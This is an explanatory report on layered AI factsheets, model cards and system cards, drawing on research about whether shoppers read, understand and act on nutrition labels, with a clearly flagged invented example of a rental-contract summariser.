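# Layered factsheets for AI systems: what research on nutrition labels says about whether people read, understand and act on mandatory information

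## What is a layered AI factsheet, and why is it compared to a nutrition label?

A layered AI factsheet describes an AI system in two parts. Every user sees a short summary, and a user who wants more detail can open a longer account, such as by clicking a link. The summary covers what the system can do, what it is for, who made it, and what it was made from. Advocates often compare these factsheets to the nutrition label on packaged food, which has been mandatory in the United States since 1994 and which researchers have studied ever since.

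Suppose a small company, Harrow Lane, sells a tool called LeaseReader that summarises rental contracts for tenants. Both are invented, and so are all the figures. The factsheet might look like this:

| | First layer (on the start screen) | Second layer (twelve pages, behind a link) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Summarises home rental contracts in English and flags clauses on deposits, repairs and notice. Misses about 1 such clause in 12. | Misses 5% of clauses in typed contracts and 22% in scanned ones; four fifths of the test clauses came from typed contracts. Results by type of clause, with the date and method of the tests. |
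| Purpose | For tenants checking a contract before they sign. Not for commercial property. No substitute for a lawyer. | Uses the company tested, uses it ruled out and why, known failures such as handwritten changes. |
| Source | Made by Harrow Lane on a language model from another company. | Name and version of that model, origin of the 40,000 contracts that Harrow Lane used to adapt it, address for complaints. |

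A tenant with a typed contract loses little by stopping at the first layer, but a tenant with a scanned one sees "1 in 12" there when the rate that applies to her is more than 1 in 5. She finds that out only if she opens the link. The access rate is the share of users who open the link, or the share of occasions on which they do.

Mandatory disclosure is a rule that makes a seller or operator publish set facts about a product and leaves the choice to the user. A law that required Harrow Lane to publish these facts but still let tenants use the tool would be an example. A safety standard would instead keep LeaseReader off the market until the 22% came down.

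### Factsheets, model cards and system cards

A factsheet, in the broad sense, is any structured document that sets out what an AI system does, what it is for, where it comes from and how it was tested. Developers write most of them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known form, the model card, a one- to two-page record that accompanies a single trained model. Its nine sections run from the model's maker and version, through its intended uses, to ethical considerations and caveats. The core of the card is test results broken down by group, so a buyer of a face-analysis model can see whether it fails more often on, say, older women than on young men.

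A system card covers a model together with its safeguards and the way people use it. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a chapter of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites Meta's argument that a card about the model alone gives an incomplete picture of the systems that use it. The same image classifier may help catch harmful posts in one system and choose what people see in another.

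Two pages was the norm at first, but AI documentation has since grown longer. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, point to technical reports on the language models Llama 2 and GPT-4 that can exceed 50 pages. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long cards, though important, "are not serving the needs of users or affected people". One remedy is to write a separate document for each kind of reader. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, did this at IBM because a model validator, a business owner and a regulator need different facts at different levels of detail. The drawback, Winecoff and Bogen note, is that somebody has to keep all the documents up to date.

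The other remedy is layering, which lets readers choose how much detail to read within a single factsheet. NTIA recommended disclosure at several levels of detail, and one group that advised the agency wanted full documentation alongside "a thoughtful summary format". The British government's transparency standard for algorithms in the public sector already has two tiers.

### The two layers on a food pack

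Many food packs carry two layers as well. The nutrition panel, on the back or side, is a table of nutrients headed "Nutrition Facts" in the United States. The American rules of 1993 required fourteen entries, including calories, saturated fat, vitamin A and iron, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Front-of-Package Nutrition Rating Systems and Symbols* (2010). Most entries also show a percent Daily Value, which is the amount in one serving as a percentage of a reference amount for a whole day.

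The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most U.S. food labels, based the daily reference amount for fat on a 2,000-calorie diet. It allotted 30% of those calories, or 600, to fat. At 9 calories per gram, that is 66.7 grams, which the agency rounded down to 65. For sodium it chose 2,400 milligrams. A serving with 13 grams of fat and 480 milligrams of sodium therefore shows 20% for both. Shoppers had trouble with grams and milligrams on earlier labels, and the percentages put everything on one scale, where 5% or less is a little and 20% or more is a lot.

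A front-of-pack label is a short nutrition symbol or summary on the front of a food package. In *Scientific advice related to nutrient profiling*, the European Food Safety Authority distinguishes between labels that only repeat numbers from the nutrition panel and labels that evaluate the food, using traffic-light colours or words like "high". Labels that evaluate the food are called interpretive labels. Some rate each nutrient separately, while others, such as the Nutri-Score in France and Germany, give the whole product a single letter grade.

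The nutrition box that FDA proposed in January 2025 combines figures and judgement. In the example in FDA's *Learn More About the Proposed Nutrition Info Box* (2025), a serving has 5% of the Daily Value for saturated fat, marked "Low", 7% for sodium, marked "Med", and 20% for added sugars, marked "High". Shoppers can see from the words whether 7% is a lot, and from the figures how it differs from 19%, which also counts as "Med". The former FDA official Mayne (2026) pointed out in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* that the proposal was still not final in early December 2026. American packs therefore have a mandatory nutrition panel but no mandatory summary on the front.

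In the comparison with AI, "nutrition label" can mean either layer. NTIA describes an AI nutrition label as a brief, standardised and comparable presentation of the most important facts about a model, which is the role of a first layer. But the food label NTIA compares it to is the Nutrition Facts panel, which is the more detailed second layer on packs that also have a front label.

### How the comparison reached AI

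Until the late 1960s, American food labels gave little information about nutrients. Federal rules in 1973 set a format for nutrition labels, but using it was voluntary unless a manufacturer added nutrients or made a nutrition claim. Vague claims multiplied in the 1980s, and in 1990 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, complained that the grocery store had "become a Tower of Babel". Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act that November, and the final rules followed in January 1993. According to FDA's *Important NLEA Dates*, nutrition labelling became mandatory on 8 May 1994, and two months later for meat and poultry.

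Computer scientists applied the nutrition label to privacy before they applied it to AI. A team from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft designed a "privacy nutrition label" to sit on top of existing privacy policies, and in user tests people found information faster and more accurately with it than with other formats. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) cited that work and proposed a label for the data that developers use to build AI models. The prototype has seven modules, ranging from a simple list of facts such as file size, licence and share of missing cells to a more technical statistical model of the data. Unlike a food label, it was meant mainly for data specialists.

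Holland and colleagues based their case for the food label as a model largely on polls of shoppers. More than 80% said they looked at Nutrition Facts when deciding what to buy or eat, and about a third said they had stopped buying some food because of what they read. Holland and colleagues acknowledged that some researchers doubted whether the benefits justified the costs, and that research had focused more on consumers than on industry.

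Mitchell and colleagues, who presented the model card at a conference in January 2019, made less use of the nutrition label comparison. They suggested that a dataset nutrition label could accompany a card, and they took the idea for their section on unsuitable uses from warning labels on food and toys. Richards and colleagues at IBM expected standards to emerge eventually and to be useful for some purposes, "like nutrition labels", but expected many kinds of factsheet until then.

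By 2024 the US government agency NTIA was also using the comparison, pointing to a mock-up called "AI Nutrition Facts" by the software company Twilio. Like Sullivan, it mainly argued that people cannot compare products when each maker chooses what to disclose. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source, down to the 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", so readers cannot tell whether it had less to report or chose to leave details out.

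### Four steps between a label and a changed decision

Standardising a label makes comparison possible. Whether anyone compares is a separate matter. For a disclosure to work through its users, they have to notice it, read it, understand it and act on it, and some drop out at every step. The share of users it affects is a product:

share affected = P(notice) × P(read given notice) × P(understand given read) × P(act given understood)

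Here P stands for probability, and each "given" restricts the count to people who completed the previous step. Suppose 100 tenants open LeaseReader, again with invented numbers. Half of them, 50, notice the factsheet, and half of those, 25, read it. Sixty percent of the readers, 15, understand it. One in five of these, 3 people, do something they would not otherwise have done, such as paying a lawyer to check the contract. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.03.

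None of the four factors is very low by itself, but their product is only 3 in 100. Perfectly clear wording would raise the third factor from 0.6 to 1 and the result to 5 in 100. A pop-up that nobody could miss would instead raise the result to 6 in 100. For facts that appear only in the second layer, the share of users who open that layer replaces the first two factors. If 5% open the link and the other two factors stay the same, the result is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 6 users in 1,000. Whether such shares count as small depends on the stakes and the number of users. For example, 3% of a million tenants is 30,000 people.

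Food researchers' explanations for the losses fit this chain fairly well. *The impact of interpretive and reductive front-of-pack labels on food choice* lists time pressure, difficulty in understanding, and competing priorities such as taste, price and habit. Front-of-pack labels address the first two because their prominent position makes them easier to notice and their simple format makes them quicker to understand. They can do less about competing priorities, such as when a shopper knows that biscuits are sugary but still wants them.

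The formula simplifies in two ways. Because it multiplies four terms, it leaves out people who act without understanding, such as those put off by a red symbol on a product they could not have described. It also counts every changed decision equally, whether good or bad. For example, a tenant might read that LeaseReader "misses 1 clause in 12", stop using it, and then miss one clause in three on her own.

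### The route through producers

A disclosure rule can also help people who never read the disclosure, by prompting companies to improve their products. Harrow Lane might fix the handling of scans before it has to publish that 22%, which would benefit every tenant with a scanned contract, including those who ignored the factsheet. In food policy, this is called reformulation. According to the Institute of Medicine, FDA wanted the new American label from the beginning to clear up confusion, help people choose healthier diets, and give companies an incentive to improve their food.

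This route may still need some readers. A company may act because it expects attentive customers, journalists or competitors to look, or because the rule made it measure something for the first time. The design of the label matters too. Under the limits in FDA's proposed box, a soup maker who cut sodium from 20% of the Daily Value to 19% would change the rating from "High" to "Med", a visible reward that a purely numerical label does not offer. The maker would then have little reason to cut sodium further to 15%, because the rating would still be "Med".

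The corresponding hope for AI is that writing a factsheet makes developers examine their own system more closely. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 21 empirical papers and found mixed evidence for this. They also looked at 37 proposed documentation methods, only eight of which had any empirical evidence to guide their design, use or evaluation.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have five main ways of studying labels, and most of them catch only part of the chain.

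- Self-report surveys can cover a whole country cheaply, but they record what people believe or like to say about their habits, which is not always what they do.
- Eye tracking, in which a camera follows a person's gaze, shows whether and for how long someone looked at a label, though not what they took from it.
- Laboratory experiments can assign people at random to different labels and test their objective understanding, meaning whether they answer questions about the label correctly, but the participants know that someone is studying them and often spend no money of their own.
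- Field trials, which try out labels in real settings such as supermarkets and record real purchases, measure the outcome of all four steps together and so cannot by themselves reveal where people dropped out.
- Before-and-after studies of sales can follow a whole market for years, but prices, recipes and diet news change over the same period, and a rule that takes effect nationwide on one day leaves few unlabelled shops for comparison.

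Estimates of how much people use nutrition labels can vary considerably with the research method. 80% of shoppers reported looking at the panel, but *Labels Affect Food Choices, but in What Ways?* cites a grocery-store study in which the look lasted about 0.7 seconds. Both figures may be right, since a glance counts as looking even though it isn't reading.

Researchers also can't simply multiply the rates of reading, understanding and acting found in different kinds of study. Laboratory participants read the label because the experimenter put it in front of them. People who read labels unprompted are probably more interested in nutrition than the average participant, and may understand more and act more often.

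Evidence on producers is even harder to combine. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a systematic review, drew on studies that used scanned label data, documents or manufacturers' own reports. The studies' outcomes differed so much that the reviewers could only summarise them in words.

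## Do shoppers read nutrition labels?

Most shoppers say they read nutrition labels, but most don't on any given purchase. About four in five American adults say they use the nutrition panel at least sometimes. When interviewers stopped European shoppers who had just chosen a product, about one in six said they had looked for nutrition information on it. The figures differ partly because people overstate how often they read labels, and partly because of how the questions are worded, since someone who reads one label in five can truthfully answer "sometimes".

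### What people say

The federal figures come from two surveys. In one, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), interviewers ask adults how often they use the Nutrition Facts panel when deciding to buy a food. In a report for the US Department of Agriculture, *Who Regularly Uses the Nutrition Facts Label?*, Restrepo (2025) found that 79% answered "sometimes", "most of the time" or "always" between 2017 and March 2020. That share had already risen from 62% in 2005–06 to 80% in 2009–10.

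The FDA ran its own survey in autumn 2019. Wu, Lando and colleagues report in *Consumer Behaviors, Knowledge, and Perceptions Related to the Nutrition Facts Label* that 87% of 2,199 adults looked at the label at least occasionally. When buying a food for the first time, 23% said they always used it, 34% most of the time and 31% sometimes. These seem to be percentages of the adults who look at labels, not of all adults. They add up to 88%, and 88% of 87% is about 77%, close to the 76% of all adults that Restrepo quotes from the same survey. The response rate was 28%, and people who care about food may have been more likely to reply.

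The newest figure comes from the International Food Information Council (IFIC, 2026), an industry-funded group. It is also 79%, in this case the share of Americans who check nutrition or ingredient information on packs at least sometimes.

Interviews show that some of these answers are wrong. Before NHANES added new label questions, Massey, Dunston and Cortes (2016), in *Results of Cognitive Testing of Flexible Consumer Behavior Survey (FCBS) Questions*, tested them on 65 people and asked how each person had arrived at an answer. One man answered "sometimes" to several questions, then said he paid no attention to the label. Another respondent avoided "never" because it sounded too extreme, and added, "I don't think I've ever seen it." Some people with health problems described what their doctor had told them to do instead of what they did. The interviews show how false answers come about,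 but they can't be used to estimate how common such answers are because the researchers recruited many people with little schooling.

### What people do in the shop

For *Nutrition knowledge, and use and understanding of nutrition information on food labels*, Grunert, Wills and Fernández-Celemín (2010) watched shoppers in three large British retailers, interviewed 2,019 of them on the spot and received 921 questionnaires they returned from home. Observers at the end of an aisle noted whether a shopper looked at the front of a pack or elsewhere on it. An interviewer then asked whether the shopper had looked for nutrition information on the product just chosen, rather than asking about habits in general. Anyone who said yes had to name a nutrient and point to where it appeared on the pack.

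The British shoppers were part of a survey of 11,781 people in six countries. *Nutrition Labeling to Prevent Obesity*, a 2012 review of European evidence, reports that two thirds of all those surveyed looked at the front of the pack and fewer than 15% looked anywhere else. The nutrition panel is usually on the back, so fewer than 15% can have read it on that purchase. In total, 16.8% had looked for nutrition information, including summaries on the front. This share ranged from 8.8% in France to 27% in Britain, where front-of-pack labels were common and had long been publicly debated.

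The 16.8% is self-reported, although the review treats it as observed behaviour. Shoppers answered within a minute or so of choosing, with the product in hand, and could back up what they said. Some may still have wanted to please the interviewer, in which case the true rate is lower. The survey covered six kinds of product, and people looked more often when buying yoghurt or breakfast cereal than when buying crisps, sweets or soft drinks. Asked for their main reason for choosing a product, 52% named taste and 8% named health or nutrition.

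### Which parts of the panel people look at

An observer at the end of an aisle can see that someone is holding a pack but not which line she is reading. Eye tracking can pick out the line. Graham and Jeffery (2011), in *Predictors of nutrition label viewing during food purchase decision making*, showed 203 adults in Minnesota 64 foods on a computer, one at a time. Each screen had a photograph, a description, the price, the ingredients and the Nutrition Facts panel, and the participant clicked to say whether she would buy the food. (Nearly nine in ten participants were women.)

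Participants spent an average of 1.1 seconds on the nutrition panel, out of about 5.8 seconds on all five items. They spent 2.1 seconds on the description and 0.6 on the price. Graham and Jeffery counted a line of the panel as viewed if the eye rested on it for at least a twentieth of a second, roughly the minimum for reading anything. By this low threshold, between 40% and 60% of participants viewed most lines on an average label. Viewing the panel was also easier than in a shop, because it was already on the screen and participants didn't have to turn a pack over.

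Participants paid less attention to items lower on the panel. People who looked at calories also tended to look at serving information and fat, which are next to calories at the top. Vitamins, minerals and the percent Daily Value entry, at the bottom, got the least attention. Sugar was in the lower half, and on an average label 37% of the women and 19% of the men looked at it. Yet in Restrepo's data 73% of adults say they use the sugar figure at least sometimes, almost the same share as for calories. Public concern about sugar may have grown between the two studies, so its position may not fully explain why so few participants looked at it.

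Graham and Jeffery also varied where the whole panel appeared on the screen. Their companion paper on the same participants, *Location, location, location* (2011), found that people looked more at panels in the centre than at panels on either side.

A label on the front of the pack attracts more attention, and people also see it sooner. In *To See or Not to See*, a 2015 eye-tracking study with crackers and cereals, participants first looked at any nutrition information after 2.4 seconds if the pack had a front label and after 7.9 seconds if it had only the nutrition panel. On packs with both, they looked at the front label after about 2 seconds and the panel after nearly 10. Shoppers in Minnesota typically spent 5.8 seconds on a pack, which would have been too short to reach the panel. European shoppers spent about 35 seconds per product at the shelf, but that included finding the product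 and comparing it with others.

Haste seems to worsen shoppers' choices by reducing how much they look at. *The Application of Biometric Approaches in Agri-Food Marketing*, a 2023 review, cites an experiment in which hurried shoppers chose well among the items they had seen. One young mother in Massey and colleagues' interviews said she never had time for labels because she always shopped with her baby.

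Small print and clutter make the panel slower to use. European rules allow print in which a lower-case x is 1.2 millimetres tall, or 0.9 millimetres on small packs. *Can We Trust AI Agents in the Supermarket?* (Berengueres, 2026) adds that the panel is often on a curved surface or near a seam, but does not test how much this reduces reading. The evidence on layout is a little better. Graham and Jeffery cite earlier work in which people's eyes moved somewhat haphazardly over a standard label, but more systematically when the nutrients were coloured red, amber and green. *Seeing through the forest*, an eye-tracking paper from 2020, cites a comparison of two kinds of front-of-pack label in which people took in warnings faster than nutrition facts, and with fewer pauses of the eye.

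How long people look at a label also depends on the food. Participants in Minnesota looked longest at the panels of pizza, soup, yoghurt and similar foods, less at those of ice cream and biscuits, and least at those of fruit and vegetables. People seem not to bother checking when they think they already know whether a food is healthy.

### Who reads

In surveys, education makes the largest difference to whether people say they use nutrition labels. Restrepo found that adults with at least four years of college were 21 percentage points more likely to report using the nutrition panel than adults who had not finished high school, after allowing for income, age and other characteristics. Women were 13 points more likely than men to report using it, and age made no clear difference.

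Graham and Jeffery's eye-tracking study, by contrast, found few differences between social groups, and people with a four-year degree tended to look at the panel least. Educated people may be more aware that they ought to read labels, and so report in surveys that they read them more than they do. But only 19 of the study's 203 participants had stopped at high school or vocational training, so it could easily have missed a modest gap. In the European shops, where people had to point to what they had read, shoppers from lower social grades still read less, partly because they knew less about nutrition and were less interested in healthy eating. So the education gap is probably real but smaller than the 21 points in the American survey.

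In every kind of study, shoppers who are more interested in nutrition or know more about it are more likely to read labels. In *Who is missing the message?*, an analysis of American adults, the odds of checking labels were 2.3 times as high among people with good nutrition knowledge and beliefs, and about half as high among people unaware that diet affects disease. A 2019 eye-tracking study, *Who Buys Products with Nutrition and Health Claims?*, found that knowledgeable and health-motivated shoppers looked longer at health claims on packs, but it did not cover the nutrition panel.

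Illness gives people a reason to read a particular line of the label. People with diabetes told Massey and colleagues that they checked sugar, and those with high blood pressure checked salt. Healthy respondents often said the label was not meant for them. People's views of their own health matter as much as their actual health. In *Who is missing the message?*, overweight people who thought their weight was about right had half the odds of using labels compared with those who knew they were overweight. In the European survey, older people were more interested in healthy eating than younger people but knew less about nutrition, and age had no overall effect on whether people looked at labels.

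Most people who don't read nutrition labels have reasons other than difficulty with the label. *Nutrition Facts Usage Half-Empty or Half-Full?*, in Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter, reports that the most common reasons in an earlier FDA survey were that people bought what their family liked or were satisfied with their diet or health.

### Do shoppers need to read a label more than once?

A low reading rate might be harmless if people read the label when they first buy a product and remember what they learned. If a shopper reads labels only on products that are new to her, and those make up one in six of her purchases, interviewers would find her reading labels on 17% of her purchases, which is the European figure. She would still have read the label on every product she buys.

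Some shoppers do behave like this. About a quarter of the Europeans who said they had looked for nutrition information had not examined the pack while being observed, and 91% of that quarter had bought the product before. They were probably remembering an earlier look. One respondent with a thyroid condition told Massey and colleagues that they had stopped checking labels because a health care provider had given them a list of approved foods: "I have my list and I stick to it."

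The American surveys suggest that such shoppers are a minority. When FDA asked about first purchases, only 23% of label users, or about 20% of all adults, said they always checked the label. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how often they read labels. If people mainly read labels the first time they bought a product, many more should report reading them for first purchases than for purchases in general, but slightly fewer did (76% against 79%). Restrepo attributes the difference to the dates and wording of the two surveys, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it doesn't support the objection.

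Shoppers who learn about a product once also have to remember what they learned. In *Front-of-Package Protein Labels on Cereal Create Health Halos*, a 2024 study, 64% of participants agreed that they had looked at the nutrition facts on the front of two cereal boxes. Only 21% could say which cereal had the larger serving size, although both boxes showed it. Participants might have done better on calories, since 74% of people in Restrepo's data say they regularly use the calorie count and 63% the serving size. Still, many of the participants who said they had looked can't have learned much from it.

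What shoppers remember from labels also goes out of date. In 2016 the FDA added a line for added sugars to the nutrition panel, and large producers had to print it by January 2020. Someone who chose a breakfast cereal in 2012 and has bought it without checking the label since has never seen that number. Relying on memory may explain much of the low rate of label reading in shops, but it works only while the product and the label stay the same.

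### How large is the gap?

Subtracting the European 17% from the American 79% gives a gap of 62 percentage points, which is too large, because it treats "sometimes" as if it meant "every time". A fairer comparison turns the survey answers into an expected rate per purchase. Suppose that "always" means every first purchase, "most of the time" three in four and "sometimes" one in four. FDA's figures then imply

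0.87 × (0.23 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.75 + 0.31 × 0.25) ≈ 0.49

or reading on about 49% of first purchases. The weights are guesses. With 0.6 and 0.1 in place of 0.75 and 0.25, the result is still 40%. Against 27% in British shops and 17% across the six countries, people claim roughly one and a half to three times as much reading as researchers found.

Even this ratio compares Americans in 2019 with Europeans about a decade earlier, and first purchases with whatever people were buying, much of it familiar. The ratio may therefore partly reflect differences in country, date or habit. The evidence that people overstate their reading at all is firmer, because Graham and Jeffery had both self-reports and eye-tracking data for the same 203 people, who reported looking at the parts of the panel more than the camera showed.

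## Do shoppers understand what the labels say?

Most shoppers can find a number on a nutrition panel, but many go wrong when they have to calculate with it. In a national American survey, about one adult in four could not work out from the label how many calories a whole container of ice cream held. Front-of-pack labels that rate the food with a grade, colours or a warning make it much easier to tell which of several products is healthier, but they have a far smaller effect on which product people choose.

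### Claimed and tested understanding

Researchers can measure objective understanding of a label only by setting people a task that has a right answer, not by asking whether they find the label clear. *A 20-Country Comparative Assessment of the Effectiveness of Nutri-Score vs. NutrInform Battery*, which compared two front-of-pack labels in the European Union, relied on participants' ratings of statements such as "This label is easy to interpret" on a seven-point scale. A label could score well on that scale even if most people misread it.

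In *Nutrition Label Literacy, Socio-Demographic Correlates, and Perceived Barriers Among Adult Consumers*, Noor, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked 400 shoppers in Islamabad to rate their confidence in reading labels and to answer six questions about a pack of biscuits. Just over half said they were confident, but 73% of that group got fewer than the four correct answers needed for an adequate score. Among the less confident the share was about 90%, so confidence was only a weak guide to ability. Young people's opinions of their own knowledge are no more reliable, according to *Can kids identify unprocessed fruit as healthier than an ultra-processed sugar-sweetened beverage*. Between 5% and 20% of those in the six countries surveyed could not tell that a fresh fruit was more nutritious than a sugary drink.

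### Tests of the nutrition panel

*Patient understanding of food labels* (2006), a study by Russell Rothman and colleagues, asked 200 American primary care patients 24 questions about food labels. Of these patients, 89% said they used food labels. The average score was 69%. Scores correlated with reading ability (0.52) and more strongly with arithmetic skill (0.67), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. While 77% of the patients had ninth-grade reading skills, only 37% had ninth-grade maths skills.

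Some patients misapplied the serving size or made arithmetic mistakes, and others used irrelevant information from the label. Patients had particular trouble with low-carbohydrate products, which were then in fashion. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Poor math skills feed food label confusion* reports that only 22% could work out the net carbohydrates (roughly, those the body can digest) in two slices of low-carb bread.

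Nutrition labels are hard enough to understand that doctors use one to test literacy. In *Quick Assessment of Literacy in Primary Care*, Weiss, Mays and colleagues (2005) wanted a quick way to identify patients who struggle with health information. They tried five kinds of material, including a prescription and a consent form for a heart procedure. Scores on questions about the label from a pint of ice cream agreed best with scores on a longer, established literacy test. In the resulting test, the Newest Vital Sign, an interviewer hands the patient the label and asks six questions. Four require arithmetic, and two ask whether someone with a peanut allergy could safely eat the ice cream, which contains peanut oil. The 250 English-speaking patients in the original study averaged 3.4 correct answers, and the 250 Spanish-speaking patients averaged 1.6.

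Persoskie, Hennessy and Nelson (2017) put the four arithmetic questions to about 3,200 adults in a national postal survey, reported in *US Consumers' Understanding of Nutrition Labels in 2013*. The questions are about a container with four half-cup servings, each with 250 calories, 30 grams of carbohydrate and 9 grams of saturated fat.

| Question | Calculation | Right, all adults | Right, no high school diploma | Right, four-year degree |
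|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many calories are in the whole container? | 4 × 250 = 1,000 | 76% | 39% | 83% |
| How much can you eat if you are allowed 60 g of carbohydrate? | 60 ÷ 30 = 2 servings, or 1 cup | 79% | 54% | 88% |
| You usually eat 42 g of saturated fat a day, including one serving of this. How much is left without it? | 42 − 9 = 33 g | 58% | 25% | 70% |
| What share of a 2,500-calorie day is one serving? | 250 ÷ 2,500 = 10% | 59% | 19% | 75% |

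Only 54% of people with a four-year degree answered all four correctly. The sums are short, and in *The Newest Vital Sign* (2018), Weiss mentions a study in which having a calculator made no difference to the results. Many people may therefore struggle more with choosing the right figures than with the arithmetic.

The national percentages are rough. Weiss advises against letting people read the questions and write the answers themselves, because that makes the test harder, but Persoskie and colleagues ran it that way, by post. They also counted blank answers as wrong. However, only 35% of the households replied, and people who have trouble reading were probably less likely to do so, which would have raised the scores. The test is also harder than ordinary shopping. Its designers chose questions that separate strong readers from weak ones, whereas a shopper comparing two yoghurts may only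 need to see which number is larger. In Islamabad, 67% of shoppers could pick out an allergen, but at most 29% answered any given arithmetic question correctly.

### Why serving sizes mislead

The figures on a nutrition panel describe one serving, and people often eat more or less than that. In the Vanderbilt study, patients had to work out the carbohydrates in a 20-ounce bottle of soda that held 2.5 servings. Suppose the panel on such a bottle lists 27 grams per serving. The reader has to find the number of servings, usually printed above the nutrients, and multiply:

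27 g × 2.5 = 67.5 g

Someone who drinks the whole bottle but stops reading at the first figure counts only 40% of the carbohydrates. 37% of the patients answered this question correctly. *Improving the design of nutrition labels to promote healthier food choices*, a review, describes a study of 90 health centre patients in which 86% assumed a packaged food was a single serving even when it held several.

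People can also make the opposite mistake. When the serving was a whole bagel and the question was about half of one, only just over half of the Vanderbilt patients answered correctly. Either mistake may lead a patient with diabetes to misjudge a meal that affects her blood sugar.

Serving sizes can also distort comparisons between products. If one breakfast cereal has 6 grams of sugar in a 30-gram serving and another has 10 grams in a 60-gram serving, the first lists less sugar per serving, but it is 20% sugar and the second is 17%. A shopper who wants less sugar and compares only those two figures will pick the more sugary cereal.

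Rothman's team suggested that smaller items show totals for the whole container, so that shoppers would not have to multiply by a number of servings such as 2.5. The FDA revised the panel in 2016, after these studies had collected their data, and Persoskie and colleagues expected the new version to spare readers some calculations, such as total calories per package. Shoppers may therefore make fewer errors about whole packages today, but they still have to calculate what share of a day's calories a serving provides.

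### Why percent Daily Values mislead

The percent Daily Value puts all the nutrients on one scale, but readers need to know what the percentage refers to. A figure of 20% for fat means that a serving contains one-fifth of the reference amount for a whole day, not that the serving is one-fifth fat. FDA based that reference amount, 65 grams, on a 2,000-calorie diet. For someone who eats 2,500 calories, the same rule would allow about 83 grams, so a serving with 13 grams of fat would come to 16% instead of 20%.

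The percentage also depends on the serving size. If the soda bottle's label lists 27 grams of carbohydrate per serving as 9%, the whole bottle of 2.5 servings provides 22.5%, which is above the 20% that counts as a lot. The percentage doesn't show whether a lot is good or bad, so shoppers have to know already that 20% is good for iron but bad for sodium.

Rothman and colleagues suggested studying labels without the percentages, which they thought were confusing. In Islamabad, only 15% of shoppers could express an amount of sodium as a percentage of the daily limit, the hardest of the six questions. This is harder than reading an American label, which already prints the percentage. The result therefore shows that people find such percentages hard to calculate, but it doesn't show that they misread printed ones.

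### Are grades, colours and warnings easier to understand?

Interpretive labels leave shoppers less to work out for themselves. In *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018) compared four of these labels with one that gave only figures. They showed 12,015 people in 12 countries three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals from an invented brand. Participants ranked each set by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of the five labels, assigned at random. A ranking counted as correct only if all three products were in the right order.

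All five labels increased correct rankings compared with no label, by the amounts shown in the table. The last column compares each label with Reference Intakes, the figures-only label. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of a larger improvement were three times as high as with Reference Intakes.

| Label | What it shows | Pizzas | Cakes | Cereals | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade from A (green) to E (red) | +47% | +229% | +95% | 3.07 |
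| Multiple Traffic Lights | Red, amber or green for each nutrient | +30% | +143% | +50% | 1.77 |
| Health Star Rating | Stars for the whole product | +19% | +87% | +46% | 1.37 |
| Warning symbol | A warning for each nutrient over a limit | +13% | +92% | +40% | 1.28 |
| Reference Intakes | Amounts and percentages only | +12% | +17% | +27% | 1 |

Nutri-Score came first in every country, which Egnell and colleagues attribute to its colours and single overall grade. But when Talati, Egnell and colleagues reported people's opinions of the labels in *Consumers' Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (2019), based on a survey of the same size in the same 12 countries, the most favourable ratings went to Multiple Traffic Lights, which had come second to Nutri-Score on understanding.

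The ranking task particularly suits letter grades. If three pizzas carry three different letters, a participant can put them in order without knowing anything about nutrition, whereas someone using traffic lights has to decide whether a red for salt outweighs a green for sugar. The mock packs had no nutrition panel. Two members of the research team, Serge Hercberg and Chantal Julia, also belong to the French group that developed Nutri-Score. The choice of task partly explains the size of Nutri-Score's lead, but none of these points overturns the finding that all four interpretive labels worked better than plain figures.

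The warning symbol, the type of label Chile made mandatory in 2016, may have ranked low more because participants overlooked it than because they misunderstood it. Fewer than half of the participants who had it on their packs remembered seeing it, compared with 62% across all five labels. Among participants who remembered their label, warnings rose to second place. That comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people who remember a label may also be more careful participants.

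### Better understanding, similar choices

Front-of-package nutrition labels help shoppers identify healthier products more than they lead shoppers to choose them. *Consumer effects of front-of-package nutrition labeling* (Ikonen, Sotgiu and colleagues, 2019) pooled 1,594 results from 114 articles and expressed each as a correlation between the presence of a label and an outcome. Labels that rate the whole product had an average correlation of 0.37 with identifying the healthier option, but only 0.02 with choosing it. The corresponding correlations were 0.27 and 0.09 for labels that give only figures, and 0.18 and 0.08 for labels that rate individual nutrients.

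For whole-product ratings, the label is associated with about 14% of the variation in identifying healthier food and about 0.05% of the variation in choosing it. These percentages are the squared correlations. Ikonen and colleagues found no clear effect of any of the three types of label on how much people ate, although only 11 articles had measured it.

These averages are a poor basis for ranking the formats. They seem to show that plain figures work better than labels that judge single nutrients, the opposite of what Egnell and colleagues found. But Ikonen and colleagues grouped traffic lights and warnings with claims such as "low in salt", which manufacturers use to sell food. Once they adjusted for differences between the studies, the order changed and the formats no longer differed in their effect on choice. Warning labels had the strongest link to healthier choices of any individual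 format, but it was still weak, at 0.14.

A later systematic review covered 221 articles found in searches up to July 2022. From the randomised trials, the review concluded with moderate certainty that front-of-pack labels probably improve understanding, choices and purchases, and that interpretive labels do more than non-interpretive ones. No interpretive label consistently outperformed the others. These findings are compatible with the tiny correlations for choice, because researchers can be fairly confident that an effect exists even when it is small.

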